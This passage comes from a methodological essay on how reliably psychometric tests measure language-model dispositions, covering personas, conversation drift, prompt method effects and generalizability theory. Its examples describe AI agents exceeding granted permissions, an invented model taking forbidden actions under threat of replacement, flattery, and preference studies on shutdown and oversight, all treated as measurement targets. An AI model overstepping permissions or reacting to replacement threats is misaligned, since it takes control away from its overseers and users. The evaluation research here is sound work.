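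That argument assumes that the questionnaire measures a model about as precisely as it measures a person. The researchers shuffled the answer options, and if a model is sensitive to their order, this will produce errors that look like instability. They calculated the correlations separately for each of the five seeds and then averaged them. Averaging each character's scores over the seeds before correlating them would have removed some of this error. So part of the 57 percent may be poor measurement of fairly steady characters.

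The result from longer conversations is harder to explain away. When the conversations grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to about 0.16, while its ipsative stability hardly changed. Each character still had a steady profile of values, but the profiles had become more alike. As the conversations went on, they moved toward the profile that Mixtral showed without any persona instruction or conversation.

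In terms of latent state–trait theory, the trait variance between personas shrank, and the scores increasingly reflected the default profile of the weights. This also limits the use of ipsative stability. A tester can calculate it for a single model without a population, but a high value may reflect only the model's default profile, not the persona's.

Rank-order stability varied widely across three behavioral tasks. When the characters decided how many of their ten coins to give to a beggar, the highest stability was 0.31. When they found a stranger's bag of gold, no model exceeded 0.16. When the well-known people planned how much time to spend on religion, three models reached 0.66 to 0.68. In the more stable models, characters with higher benevolence scores on the questionnaire gave more coins, but the correlation was weak, at below 0.3.

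### Do newer models stay in character?

In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in December 2025. The persona instructions described someone with strong, moderate or few signs of ADHD. In one experiment, each model talked about its working day for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model filled in a questionnaire about itself, scored from 0 to 36. Three of the models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, also rated all the conversations, including their own, on the matching observer form.

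The models' self-ratings barely changed. For personas with strong signs of ADHD, the average was 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. Observers' ratings of the same conversations fell from 17.5 to 14.0, and their ratings of personas with moderate signs fell from 13.2 to 10.8. For the strong version, observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The steady self-descriptions are weak evidence of a steady character, because the instruction was still in the context when the model answered the questionnaire, and the model could have taken its answers from there. The observers saw only what the persona did with its day. They rated all the text up to that point, so their ratings may understate the change. If each rating is an average over that text, the last six turns alone would score about 11.4, a fall of six points instead of three and a half.

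Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also offer less interesting explanations. The conversation may have drifted to subjects where inattention shows less often, or the raters may treat long texts differently.

The older models' questionnaire answers changed in long conversations and the newer models' did not, but the experiments also used different instructions, so this doesn't prove that models have improved. Kovač and colleagues gave the older models little more than a name and asked about values that weren't in the instruction. In the newer experiment, the instruction described the same characteristics that the questionnaire measured.

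### Who writes the population?

People recruited for a psychology study already differ from one another, whereas an experimenter creates the differences between personas by writing different descriptions. The more those descriptions differ, the greater the trait variance.

The share of variance due to differences between personas depends on which personas are included. In the first experiment of Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, which used separate short conversations, self-description scores averaged 1.2 for the persona with few signs of ADHD, 18.5 for moderate and 29.0 for strong, with standard deviations within each group of 1.5, 4.0 and 2.6. If these three personas are the whole population, differences between them make up about 94 percent of the variance, close to the 92 percent that the researchers attributed to the persona in their own analysis. With the same models, questions and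 answers, the share is 71 percent if only the moderate and strong personas are included, and 98 percent if only the two extremes are.

Kovač and colleagues also did not choose the Tolkien characters at random. They started with those who had long Wikipedia pages, then replaced some by hand to include more women and villains. Adding villains should increase the variance in benevolence and power, which makes the low rank-order stability more striking. The choice of characters clearly mattered for one large model, Qwen-72B, which had a rank-order stability of 0.24 with the Tolkien characters and 0.46 with the well-known people.

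High consistency across personas therefore mostly shows that the model follows its instructions. Someone who simulates survey respondents needs to know that, but it does not answer the airline's question. With only one persona, the airline is in the same position as a tester with a single model, and can only report how its assistant's behavior is distributed over customers and requests.

It is also uncertain whether a persona instruction creates a new test-taker at all. Beckmann and Butlin use the word persona only for a stable profile of dispositions that the model settles into and doesn't easily leave. They find partial evidence for three: the helpful assistant, an "evil" persona that appears after certain kinds of narrow training, and one that claims to be conscious. Most characters, in their account, are shallow roles played by one of these. They mention experiments in which an assistant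 playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model in which the researchers had induced the character more deeply did not. Their example of a role without a persona of its own is Charles Darwin, who happens to be one of the 50 well-known people in *Stick to your Role!*

If this is right, many of those 110 test-takers were perhaps the same assistant playing different personas, and we would expect their profiles to drift toward the default as it fell out of character. But the account is far from settled, because the evidence for a structured space of personas comes largely from one study of three open models, and Beckmann and Butlin regard the boundaries between personas as a hypothesis.

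A persona in their sense can also change while the instruction stays the same. They describe a conversation in which a user kept asking a model about its own experience, until its internal activity had moved away from the pattern typical of the assistant and it spoke as a conscious being. A tester who defines the person by the instruction will count this as a change of state in the same person, while one who defines the person by the internal pattern will count it as a change to a different person during the session.

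### Is a model an individual or a population?

The other way to get many persons from one model is to treat each run as a person, without giving the model a description of one. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) consider two interpretations in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. GPT-4 might be one individual whose answers vary a little, or the probabilities it assigns to possible answers might be a population from which each run draws one individual. They found no agreement in earlier research and tried both.

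The researchers treated each model as one individual and gave it a single score for how readily it agrees with statements regardless of their content, for example that it is introverted and also that it is extraverted. They compared that score with those of about a million people. GPT-4 agreed more readily than 89 percent of them.

To treat a model as a population, the researchers collected 100 completed personality questionnaires in each of several settings. Without a persona or another added difference between runs, the answers varied too little to analyze, even when the researchers made the sampling more random. They got usable variation when they gave each run a short persona, or when they answered the first question themselves and let the model answer the other 59 in the same conversation. With both methods, the researchers created the differences between the persons, either through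 the persona or through the first answer.

Simulating a population of persons did not make the questionnaire valid. In human samples, its items fall into five groups, one for each of five broad personality traits. None of the three models showed this structure in any setting. Extraversion scores can therefore vary widely between simulated persons without reflecting differences in extraversion, and a consistency coefficient computed from that variance would be hard to interpret.

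### Chalmers's thread

Several philosophers have asked what a user is talking to, and some favor the conversation. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the interlocutor is best understood as a virtual entity bound to a conversation's thread of memory. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity and distinguishes it from both the abstract model and any piece of hardware.

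Beckmann and Butlin set out his reasons for rejecting the model. A model is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires fits it. The hardware is also unsuitable, because one conversation may move between servers located in several states and one server handles many conversations at once.

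These reasons are good if the question is who has the beliefs, but weaker if it is what to measure. Unchanging weights are convenient for a tester, who can use latent state–trait theory to describe a test-taker that behaves very differently from one context to another as having large state residuals.

Researchers also disagree about whether anything lasts through a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch calls the interlocutor an illusion because he thinks the steps that produce each token have too little in common to form a persisting individual. They reply that the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, and that later steps draw on these as well as on the words. If a service switches to another model halfway through, the new model has to build its own store from the transcript. Beckmann and Butlin take this to mean that a new mind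 has arrived, whereas Chalmers's thread continues across the switch. A tester who uses a hosted service has to decide whether to treat turns 5 and 15 as coming from the same subject, since different weights may have produced them.

### Thirty flatterers and seventy critics

If each conversation counts as a person, differences between conversations that start from the same prompt count as differences between persons. Suppose a user shows a model the same poem in 100 separate conversations, with the same system prompt and the same wording. By chance, the model's first reply praises the poem in 30 conversations and criticizes it in 70. The user then asks the same ten follow-up questions in each. The model tends to stay consistent with its first reply, so it flatters in 80 percent of its later answers where it began with praise and in 20 percent where it began with criticism. For simplicity,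 assume that the ten questions are equally likely to draw flattery.

The overall rate of flattery is 38 percent. The variance between conversations is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6², or about 0.076, and the variance of single answers within a conversation is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The consistency of a single answer is therefore 0.076/0.236, or about 0.32, and the consistency of the average of ten answers is 0.076/0.092, or about 0.83.

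If each conversation counts as a person, the battery has measured a stable disposition very well, in 30 flatterers and 70 critics. If the weights count as the person, there is only one test-taker, which flatters 38 percent of the time. In that case, the variance of 0.076 between conversations belongs to the state residual, because each conversation's opening reply is part of the context for every later answer.

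Unlike human test-takers, the 100 persons are identical before the first token. They share the same weights and context, so their trait variance is exactly zero. Any differences between them arise during the test, from the random draws that picked the first reply.

The second experiment in *Stable Personas* gives a rough idea of the size of such differences in real conversations, because its analysis has a separate term for the conversation. After removing the average effects of persona, model and prompt wording, about 68 percent of the remaining variance in self-descriptions and about 41 percent in observers' ratings lies between conversations. Both figures probably overstate the variation that chance alone produces. The conversation term also absorbs any effect specific to one model playing one persona, and the observers rated overlapping stretches of text, which makes their ratings of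 the same conversation more alike.

### Copying a conversation

A conversation ends when the user closes the window, and nobody can retest it two weeks later. But a tester who has saved the transcript and can still run the same weights can copy the conversation at any turn and continue each copy differently.

Copying a conversation allows better measurement than anything available with people. Sending the same next message to 50 copies shows how much of the variation is error. Sending different messages shows how responses depend on the situation, and the average over those messages estimates the conversation's trait at that turn. No copy has the other copies' questions in its context. Kovač and colleagues used this method to put each of their 40 items to a separate copy. Comparing copies made at turn 10 with copies made at turn 20 shows whether the conversation's trait has changed.

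Beckmann and Butlin did something similar with an open model, Qwen 3 32B, in a conversation where the model had come to speak as a conscious being. They asked "who are you?" ten times, and each time it called itself a ghost in the machine. Then they altered the intermediate results stored from the model's earlier turns, leaving the words unchanged, and asked ten more times. It called itself a language model every time. This small, preliminary experiment suggests that a conversation can have a disposition that persists across retests, and that the disposition depends on what is stored from its earlier turns.

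However, by using a copy, the tester can retest the conversation only as it was when it was copied. From the next token on, the copies have different histories, so on this definition they become different persons who share a past. The tester can still follow one branch over time, as in the comparison between turns 10 and 20.

The more serious difficulty is that the next user will start a new conversation and so meet a different person. Learning that one conversation has a steady tendency to flatter helps only its own user, and only if it is still open. To predict how the next conversation will go, a tester needs to know how flattery is distributed over all the conversations that may follow from the starting prompt, which in the poem example means 30 percent flatterers and 70 percent critics. This distribution is a property of the weights and the starting context. Copying a conversation makes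 it easier to measure that conversation, but a tester can learn about the distribution only by starting many conversations from the beginning.

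## Prompt variation as part of the instrument or as error

Some of a prompt's effect on a score may belong to the test, rather than to the measured unit or the situation, the two sources considered so far. Suppose a model rates itself 4 out of 5 on "I often agree with people to avoid conflict" and 2 out of 5 on "I frequently go along with others so as to avoid conflict". Its situation is the same both times, and it would be odd to say the model was in a more agreeable state the first time. The difference comes from the way of asking, and psychologists call this a method effect.

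Human questionnaires have method effects too. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both measure neuroticism, but in opposite directions. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will agree with both. The same person will do it again next week, so this isn't random error, but it doesn't measure how much they worry either.

If every change of wording creates a new occasion, a tester can reword one question fifty times and claim to have observed the model on fifty occasions, though most people would say the tester has asked one question fifty times.

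### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book as a way to handle several sources of error in one analysis. Suppose a school wants to know how well its pupils write. Each pupil writes essays on several topics, and several teachers mark every essay. The pupils are the object of measurement. Topics and teachers are facets, and each topic or teacher is a condition of its facet.

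The school would have accepted other topics and other markers just as readily. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* defines the universe of admissible observations as all the observations a decision maker would accept as substitutes for the one in hand. A pupil's universe score is the average over that universe, much as a latent trait is an average over situations.

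The question determines which source of variation is the object of measurement. In *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, several reviewers judged whether stretches of a recording contained a particular kind of fast oscillation. The same judgments can be used to estimate how likely a stretch is to contain one, which makes stretches the object, or how strict each reviewer is, which makes reviewers the object.

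Averaging over a facet divides its contribution to the error by the number of conditions. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026), a short paper from a research sprint, shows how much this matters. Hung asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and losing memory between conversations, using five question formats, five times each. In one format the model chose between two outcomes, in another it predicted that choice, and in a third it gave an exchange rate between outcomes. In the other two, it collected points until a penalty, stated in numbers or in words, became too high.

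The object of measurement was a model's profile, meaning which outcomes it likes more or less than other models do. Hung estimated a variance of 0.028 for the profile, 0.196 for the way the profile changes with the format, and 0.328 for the rest, which includes differences between repetitions. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance in an observed profile that would carry over to new formats and repetitions, is then

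0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196/formats + 0.328/(formats × repetitions))

This is 0.05 with one format and one repetition, and 0.35 with five of each. Doubling the repetitions from there raises it only to 0.38, while doubling the formats raises it to 0.52. With a single format, it would never exceed about 0.12, however many repetitions were run. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

These estimates come from only five models because the data from the other three had too many gaps. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, gave an exchange rate of zero on every item that Hung could score. The figure of 38 is therefore rough, but adding formats would clearly help more than adding repetitions.

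Averaging across conditions, such as prompts or models, removes only the error that differs between them. In Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 models rated transcripts of school mathematics lessons using several prompting strategies. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15 percent of the error in predicting how much the pupils learned. The models shared much of the remaining error, and combining their votes made the predictions worse.

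### Which facets are occasions?

Researchers can analyze the same data with either latent state–trait theory or generalizability theory. Vispoel, Xu and Schneider (2021) explain in *Interrelationships between latent state-trait theory and generalizability theory* that latent state–trait analyses separate trait, state, error and sometimes method effects, while generalizability analyses separate the universe score from several sources of error. The main difference for a tester is how the two theories treat occasions. Latent state–trait theory counts the state residual toward reliability, whereas a generalizability analysis with occasions as a random facet treats it as another source of error.

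The earlier item with variances of 5, 3 and 2 had a reliability of 0.8. In a generalizability analysis across both occasions and items, its coefficient would be 0.5, equal to its consistency.

Reliability depends heavily on whether prompt variation counts as part of the instrument or as error. In the creativity study by Haase and colleagues, originality had a reliability of 0.89 when each prompt was treated as an occasion. The reliability falls to 0.41 if the ten prompts are treated as ten ways of asking the same thing, because their effects then count as error.

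For a language model, a sensible division would treat changes in the situation it has to deal with, such as an upset user, a deadline or a different task, as occasions. Item wording, option labels, answer order and scale direction would be methods.

Whether a method effect becomes error depends on the test's design. Suppose a model tends to pick whichever option has the label A. If the tester always puts the honest answer under A, the tendency raises the honesty score on every occasion and looks like part of the trait. If the tester assigns the labels at random each time, the tendency becomes error, which averaging can remove. If the tester puts the honest answer under A on some items and under another label on the rest, the tester can estimate the tendency separately.

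Some latent state–trait models include method effects, and *A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model for Structurally Different And Interchangeable Methods* covers both kinds of method named in its title. Paraphrases of one item are plausibly interchangeable, because a tester could replace any of them with another. A self-description and a record of what the language model did are structurally different, so averaging them could hide an important disagreement.

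### Thirteen small models and five ways to say everything

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) measured how much such method effects matter in personality tests. They gave two questionnaires to 13 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The main questionnaire was the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 items and a five-point answer scale.

Each model answered as one of five personas, such as a 28-year-old DIY enthusiast who likes yoga and late-night coding. The researchers wrote or collected five versions of each persona description, five task instructions and five wordings of each item. They also used five sets of option symbols, such as 1 to 5, A to E or x1 to x5. Across the five personas, this gives 3,125 prompts per item. Only switching personas was supposed to change a prompt's meaning.

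To avoid sampling noise, they read the probability that the model gave each option instead of sampling answers. They then measured how far probability had to move along the scale to turn one prompt's distribution into another's. If one prompt always produces a 3 and another always produces a 4, the distance is 1. The average distance between prompts with the same persona and supposedly the same meaning ranged from 0.50 for a Ministral model to 1.05 for the smallest Qwen model. Someone who rewords the prompt can therefore expect the answers to move by half a point on the scale or more.

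In most models, changing the task instruction and the option symbols affected the answers more than rewording the item or the persona did. For many items, even in the 14-billion-parameter models, the four components that should not matter explained more of the variation in answers than the persona did.

That comparison depends on how different the personas are. Schwager and colleagues took them from an existing dataset and acknowledge that the descriptions may contain too little about personality to determine the answers. Personas with more sharply contrasting personalities would have produced a larger persona effect. The models are also very small by current standards, and no human group answered the same variants. The study is therefore good evidence against using small models as simulated survey respondents, but weak evidence about the largest models.

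### The error that more items cannot remove

Messing (2026) applied generalizability theory to more capable models in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing divided the variance of an evaluation's result among items, prompt variants, repetitions, temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), models, and pairwise interactions between these factors.

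In one application, a safety benchmark, three language models judged whether each of 141 responses was safe. The choice of judge contributed 43.8 percent of the variance of the average rating, and disagreements between judges about particular responses added 16.7 percent. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5 percent by itself, but differences in how the judges reacted to rewording added 12.4 percent. Noise from repeating the same prompt contributed almost nothing to the variance of the average.

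In MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, prompt wording mattered even less. All prompt terms together accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings. The wording effect was small even though the design averaged over only four wordings, compared with 200 questions, so averaging reduced it far less than it reduced the question effect.

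The difference from the personality study is probably due to both the models and the questions. A capable model can find the correct answer to a chemistry question whatever the wording, but the item "Is talkative" has no correct answer for a language model, so the wording and the option symbols can have more influence on its response.

But a small wording effect can still make the confidence intervals in a large test too narrow. Using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better, Messing compared a single judge using a single prompt with the average over three judges and five prompts. At 2,000 matches, the single judge's 95 percent confidence intervals contained that average only 78 percent of the time, less often than at 100 matches, because the additional matches narrowed the intervals around a value that depended on one judge and one wording.

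A battery of 5,000 flattery tests that all use one template has the same problem. The same reasoning applies to scaffolds, which Messing counts as prompt variants. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) treats scaffolds as a separate facet, but it covers only five models, so its coefficient of 0.25 has an interval from 0 to 0.88.

### A stable bias looks like a trait

The method effects described so far have mostly made scores less consistent, but they can also make them more consistent. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gave 56 instruction-tuned models a 300-item personality questionnaire and 24 tests of risk preference. It compared the models with large human samples, including 20,993 people who took the same personality questionnaire.

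They modeled each answer as a combination of the trait, a response bias and noise. A response bias is a tendency toward one end of the scale, or toward one labeled option, whatever the item is about. On a five-point scale, it works like this:

| | Trait | Bias | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Yes-sayer | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |

The worrier and the yes-sayer give the same answer to the first item. More items like it would not separate them, but the second item does. Half the difference between the two answers gives the trait's distance from the midpoint of 3, and their average minus 3 gives the bias.

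The same logic works for a whole sample. If people differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on the worry items will score low on the calm ones, and the correlation ρ between the two sets will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, ρ will be positive. The share of variance due to bias is (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounted for 9 percent of the variance between people and 84 percent of the variance between models. Across the five personality traits, the share was 9 to 16 percent for people and 81 to 90 percent for models.

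This bias produces high reliability on tests where all or nearly all items point the same way. On such tests, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how well items agree, was 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, where half the items pointed the other way, agreement between items fell to about zero.

Meyer and colleagues also found that each model's bias kept its direction and size, especially within one questionnaire or one type of test. This is a problem for latent state–trait theory, because a lasting preference for high numbers raises a model's score in every situation and so becomes part of the latent trait. High consistency therefore shows that something about the model lasts, but not that it is honesty or neuroticism.

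Suppose bias makes up 85 percent of the trait variance in the earlier item, which had variances of 5 for the trait, 3 for the situation and 2 for error. The average of two such items that point the same way has a consistency of 5/(5 + 3 + 1), or 0.56. If one of the two points the other way and the tester reverses its score, the bias cancels and the trait variance falls from 5 to 0.75. If the situation affects only the attribute itself, the consistency is then 0.75/(0.75 + 3 + 1), or about 0.16, even though the models, situations and error are the same.

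The 81 to 90 percent figure is specific to this sample. Forty-six of the models were open and had at most 70 billion parameters, and half of the open models had no more than about 7.5 billion. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude, had on average about half as much bias as the open ones, but more than twice as much as the average human respondent. Ten models are too few to reliably estimate the share among proprietary models.

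The paper's abstract concludes that the profiles are artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". That is right about the neuroticism scores, but the bias does seem to be a property of the models, though not the one the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

### When do two prompts ask the same thing?

Treating prompt effects as method effects requires a rule for which prompts are equivalent. Messing proposes that variants must share the same task or scoring rubric, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. One of Messing's variants for MMLU broke this rule by omitting the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses hit the length limit, so Messing excluded it. Including it and marking those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent.

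So a single prompt can decide whether a test looks robust, and researchers disagree about which prompts are equivalent. Schwager and colleagues consider the meaning unchanged when 1 to 5 is replaced with x1 to x5. On a strict reading of Messing's rule, this replacement changes the answer format, so one of the two largest effects in the 13-model study would not count as an effect of equivalent wording.

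Even paraphrases need checking, because they can easily change the situation being described. The original description of the DIY enthusiast persona says that she sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews. One supposedly equivalent version gives her "financial struggles" and "the heavy weight of economic pressure". A person with money troubles might well answer questions about worry differently. Rewording the personas had a small effect overall, so this change probably did little damage.

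Testers have to judge whether prompts are equivalent without using the model's answers, for example by asking readers to compare the prompts without seeing any results. If prompts counted as equivalent only when they produced the same answers, equivalent prompts could never show a method effect.

Changing the stakes or role in a prompt is clearly more than a change of wording. The invented model X took a forbidden action thirty times as often when it faced a deadline and the threat of replacement. A tester who treated that pressure as just another phrasing and averaged the results together would hide the most important thing about the model. Telling a model that it is an auditor rather than a salesman also changes what it ought to do.

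Many cases lie between these. "Don't overthink it" appears in one of the five instructions in the 13-model study and might change how much effort a model makes. The line about being the most creative person on the planet keeps the task the same but changes the standard. Hung's question formats are even harder to classify. The forced choices and the predictions of those choices ordered outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99), but the forced choices correlated at only 0.01 with the format that stated costs in numbers and at −0.29 with the one that stated them in words.

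If all five formats ask about the same preference, most of what looks specific to a model comes from the format. But choosing between two outcomes and deciding how much to give up for an outcome may be different things, as they can be for people, in which case the formats would not be acceptable substitutes and the differences between them would not be error. Support for human oversight was highly consistent across the formats, with a coefficient of 0.89, so claims about it are safer than claims about the other outcomes.

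I think whether to treat prompt variation as error has to depend on the claim, which fits the idea that a decision maker chooses the universe of admissible observations. For a claim about a model's average tendency to flatter, paraphrases are interchangeable and a tester should average over them. But averaging would hide important differences if the claim is that a model refuses to help with weapons. If it refuses under 95 of 100 wordings, someone looking for a wording that works can use one of the other five, so those five shouldn't be treated as measurement error.

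### Should models take human tests at all?

Some researchers would reject the questionnaires regardless of their wording. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares giving a personality test to a language model with putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

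Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and a language model isn't part of that population. The trait may also not apply to a model. Psychologists developed the concept of extraversion, for example, to describe people with bodies and social lives. Before comparing people's scores with models' scores, a researcher would have to show measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same level of the trait give each answer with the same probability.

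Human-like scores don't show that a model is responding to the content of the items. A model that picks the same option for every item of a balanced questionnaire scores near the middle of the scale, as the average person does on many traits. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, five of the 56 models gave the same number for every personality item.

This is a strong objection to reading a model's neuroticism score as neuroticism. The behavioral tasks in the 56-model study had the same problem, so replacing self-reports with behavioral tests would not by itself solve it. In a lottery task, for instance, a model may choose the risky option because it is risky or because it is labeled B. On one behavioral task, Cronbach's alpha fell to −0.52.

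Tests designed for AI systems still require a decision about what counts as an occasion. Suppose a tester builds 200 scenarios in which an agent could delete a log to hide a mistake. If the scenarios differ only in file names and phrasing, they are one situation in 200 wordings, but if they differ in who would be harmed and whether anyone is watching, they may be 200 situations with one wording each. The tester would need several wordings of each situation to separate variation due to wording from variation due to the situation. Sühr and colleagues themselves list the choice of measured unit as an open problem, so replacing human tests with tests designed for AI would not settle it.

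## One data set under each definition

The choice of person and occasion can change every coefficient without changing a single score. An invented study shows by how much. A tester runs many models as office agents, each under many personas and in several conversation histories. For every combination, the tester scores two behaviors that reflect how willing the agent is to exceed the permissions its user has granted. One is opening a restricted folder that would help with the task, and the other is changing a setting that only an administrator may change. A grader rates each behavior from 0 (the agent stays within its permissions) to 100 (it ignores them). The average score is 40 and the variance of a single score is 100, made up as follows:

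| Component | Variance | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 20 | differences between the models' average scores |
| Persona | 25 | how far a persona raises or lowers every model's scores |
| Model-by-persona | 10 | particular models' reactions to particular personas |
| History | 15 | the effect of the conversation so far, equal for all models and personas |
| Seed | 10 | random draws that make a whole rollout bolder or more cautious |
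| Wording | 10 | the phrasing of the request, drawn anew for each scored behavior |
| Residual | 10 | the grader's slips and chance effects on one behavior only |

For simplicity, both behaviors measure the same willingness equally well, the components are independent, and each behavior has its own rollout unless stated otherwise.

Suppose one agent scores 47 on one behavior. Starting from the average of 40 and adding the effects in the order of the table, the score is

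40 + 4 + 6 − 3 − 2 + 1 + 3 − 2 = 47

If the model is the person, the latent trait is 40 + 4 = 44. The persona, its interaction with the model and the history together add 1 point, so the latent state is 45, and the remaining 2 points are error. If the model with its persona is the person, the trait is 40 + 4 + 6 − 3 = 47. The history subtracts 2 points, so the latent state is again 45. The same situation therefore made the agent slightly bolder than usual under the first definition and slightly more cautious than usual under the second.

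### The model as the person

Suppose the tester draws a new persona and a new history for each model on each occasion. The trait variance is 20. The state residual includes the variances from the persona, the model-by-persona interaction and the history, which add up to 50. The remaining 30 is error. Consistency is then 0.20, occasion specificity 0.50 and reliability 0.70.

A tester who tries only one context per model would find the 0.70 but couldn't divide it between trait and situation, just as a one-day study of people couldn't. *Beyond classical metrics* (Rocha, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026), a guide to generalizability theory for researchers who record brain and heart activity, calls the missing source of variation a hidden facet. A facet is often hidden because a study includes only one condition of it, and leaving it out can make scores look more reliable than they are.

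Many testers give all models the same system prompt. Suppose that every model gets the same persona on each occasion, the persona changes between occasions, and the histories still differ from model to model. The persona's main effect then shifts every model's score equally, so it becomes part of the occasion's mean and adds nothing to the differences between models. The total variance falls from 100 to 75. Of this, 20 is trait, 25 is state residual and 30 is error, so consistency is 0.27, occasion specificity is 0.33 and reliability is 0.60.

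Consistency rises because the total variance is smaller, although the models are no steadier than before. Reliability falls because the tester has removed variance that was not error. If the models share the history as well, the total variance falls by another 15, and the coefficients become 0.33, 0.17 and 0.50. The only state variance left is the interaction between model and persona. *A novel way to quantify schizophrenia symptoms in clinical trials* similarly interprets the interaction between patient and occasion as the patient's individual state.

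Whether to leave out the persona's main effect depends on what the scores are for. Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, explain that an examiner can ignore effects that are the same for all students when ranking them, but not when their actual scores matter. A company choosing the most cautious of several models can leave out the persona's effect if it compares them under the same personas. A company that needs its agent to score below 50 has to take the persona's 25 into account, because a bold persona can raise even the most cautious model's score above the limit.

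If the tester instead keeps one persona for all models on every occasion, the model-by-persona interaction repeats each time and looks like part of the trait. The tester then finds a consistency of 30/75, or 0.40, but a third of the apparent trait variance would not carry over to a new persona.

A tester can detect this by adding a second persona as another fixed situation. Tinhof and Mayer subtract each person's trait in one situation from their trait in the other. The mean of these differences measures the general effect, and their variance measures how much people's reactions differ. In the invented study, the trait variance under each persona is 30 and the covariance between the two traits is 20. The variance of the difference is 30 + 30 − 2 × 20 = 20, and the traits correlate at 20/30, or 0.67. If every model reacted to the personas the same way, the variance of the difference would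 be zero and the correlation would be 1.

### The persona or the conversation as the person

If each combination of a model and a persona counts as a person, the trait variance is 20 + 25 + 10 = 55. Only the history variance of 15 remains in the state residual, and the error variance is still 30. Consistency is 0.55, occasion specificity 0.15 and reliability 0.70. Consistency is nearly three times as high as for the model in its own contexts, although the agents behaved the same way.

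A tester with only one model loses the variance of 20 that came from differences between models. For personas within one typical model, the total variance is 80, made up of 35 trait, 15 state residual and 30 error. The coefficients are 0.44, 0.19 and 0.63. These figures assume a typical model because the interaction variance of 10 is an average over models, and some models may react to personas much more strongly than others.

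With one model under one persona, there is no trait variance. The history contributes 15 and error contributes 30, so consistency is 0, and occasion specificity and reliability are both 15/45, or 0.33. Nacke and Mayer's within-subject reliability is also 0.33, because there is no trait variance to exclude.

Someone interested only in the weights may count everything else as error. Consistency is then 0.20, occasion specificity is 0, and reliability falls from 0.70 to 0.20. This reliability is the generalizability coefficient of a single score. Vispoel and colleagues show that common generalizability designs are special cases of latent state–trait models.

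A tester could also treat the histories as the object of measurement, for example to find out which conversations tempt agents most. Hardy and Kim made a similar choice in their study of lesson ratings, where the models and prompts were the instruments. In the invented study, the 15 from the histories would then be signal and the 20 from the models would be noise, so a single score would have a reliability of 0.15.

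To treat each conversation as a person, the tester has to score both behaviors in one rollout, on two different turns. The two scores then share the model, persona, history and seed, so 80 of the 100 lies between persons. The other 20 comes from wording and the residual. The residual may contain effects of the particular turn as well as error. Separating them would require several turns with at least two scored behaviors on each.

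Most of that 80 comes from differences between models, personas and histories. If all the conversations start from the same model, persona and history, only the 10 due to the seed remains of the 80. The total is then 30, and consistency falls from 0.80 to 0.33.

### Two behaviors in one rollout

Scoring both behaviors in one rollout also changes the results when the model counts as the person. A draw that makes the rollout bolder now raises both scores, so the analysis counts the seed's 10 as state residual instead of error. For models with their own contexts, the coefficients go from 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70 to 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80. For models with personas, they go from 0.55, 0.15 and 0.70 to 0.55, 0.25 and 0.80.

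This design needs half as many rollouts and produces higher reliability, but consistency stays the same. A tester who reports only that reliability rose from 0.70 to 0.80 may give the impression that the test now measures dispositions better.

The table lists the results in the order consistency, occasion specificity and reliability, with a claim that each would support and one that it would not. Each behavior has its own rollouts, except where the conversation is treated as the person.

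| Person | Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, separate contexts | 0.20 / 0.50 / 0.70 | Models differ in their average willingness to exceed permissions, but one score is weak evidence of a model's disposition. | The reliability is 0.70, so a high score reveals a stable disposition of the model. |
| Model, shared persona on each occasion | 0.27 / 0.33 / 0.60 | Some of the differences between models under one persona reflect dispositions that will carry over to other personas. | The models' dispositions explain 27 percent of the variation among agents in use. |
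| Model with persona | 0.55 / 0.15 / 0.70 | A model with a given persona has a moderately stable disposition across histories. | The model has the same disposition under any persona. |
| Personas within one typical model | 0.44 / 0.19 / 0.63 | Within this model, some personas are more disposed than others to exceed permissions. | This model is more disposed to exceed permissions than other models are. |
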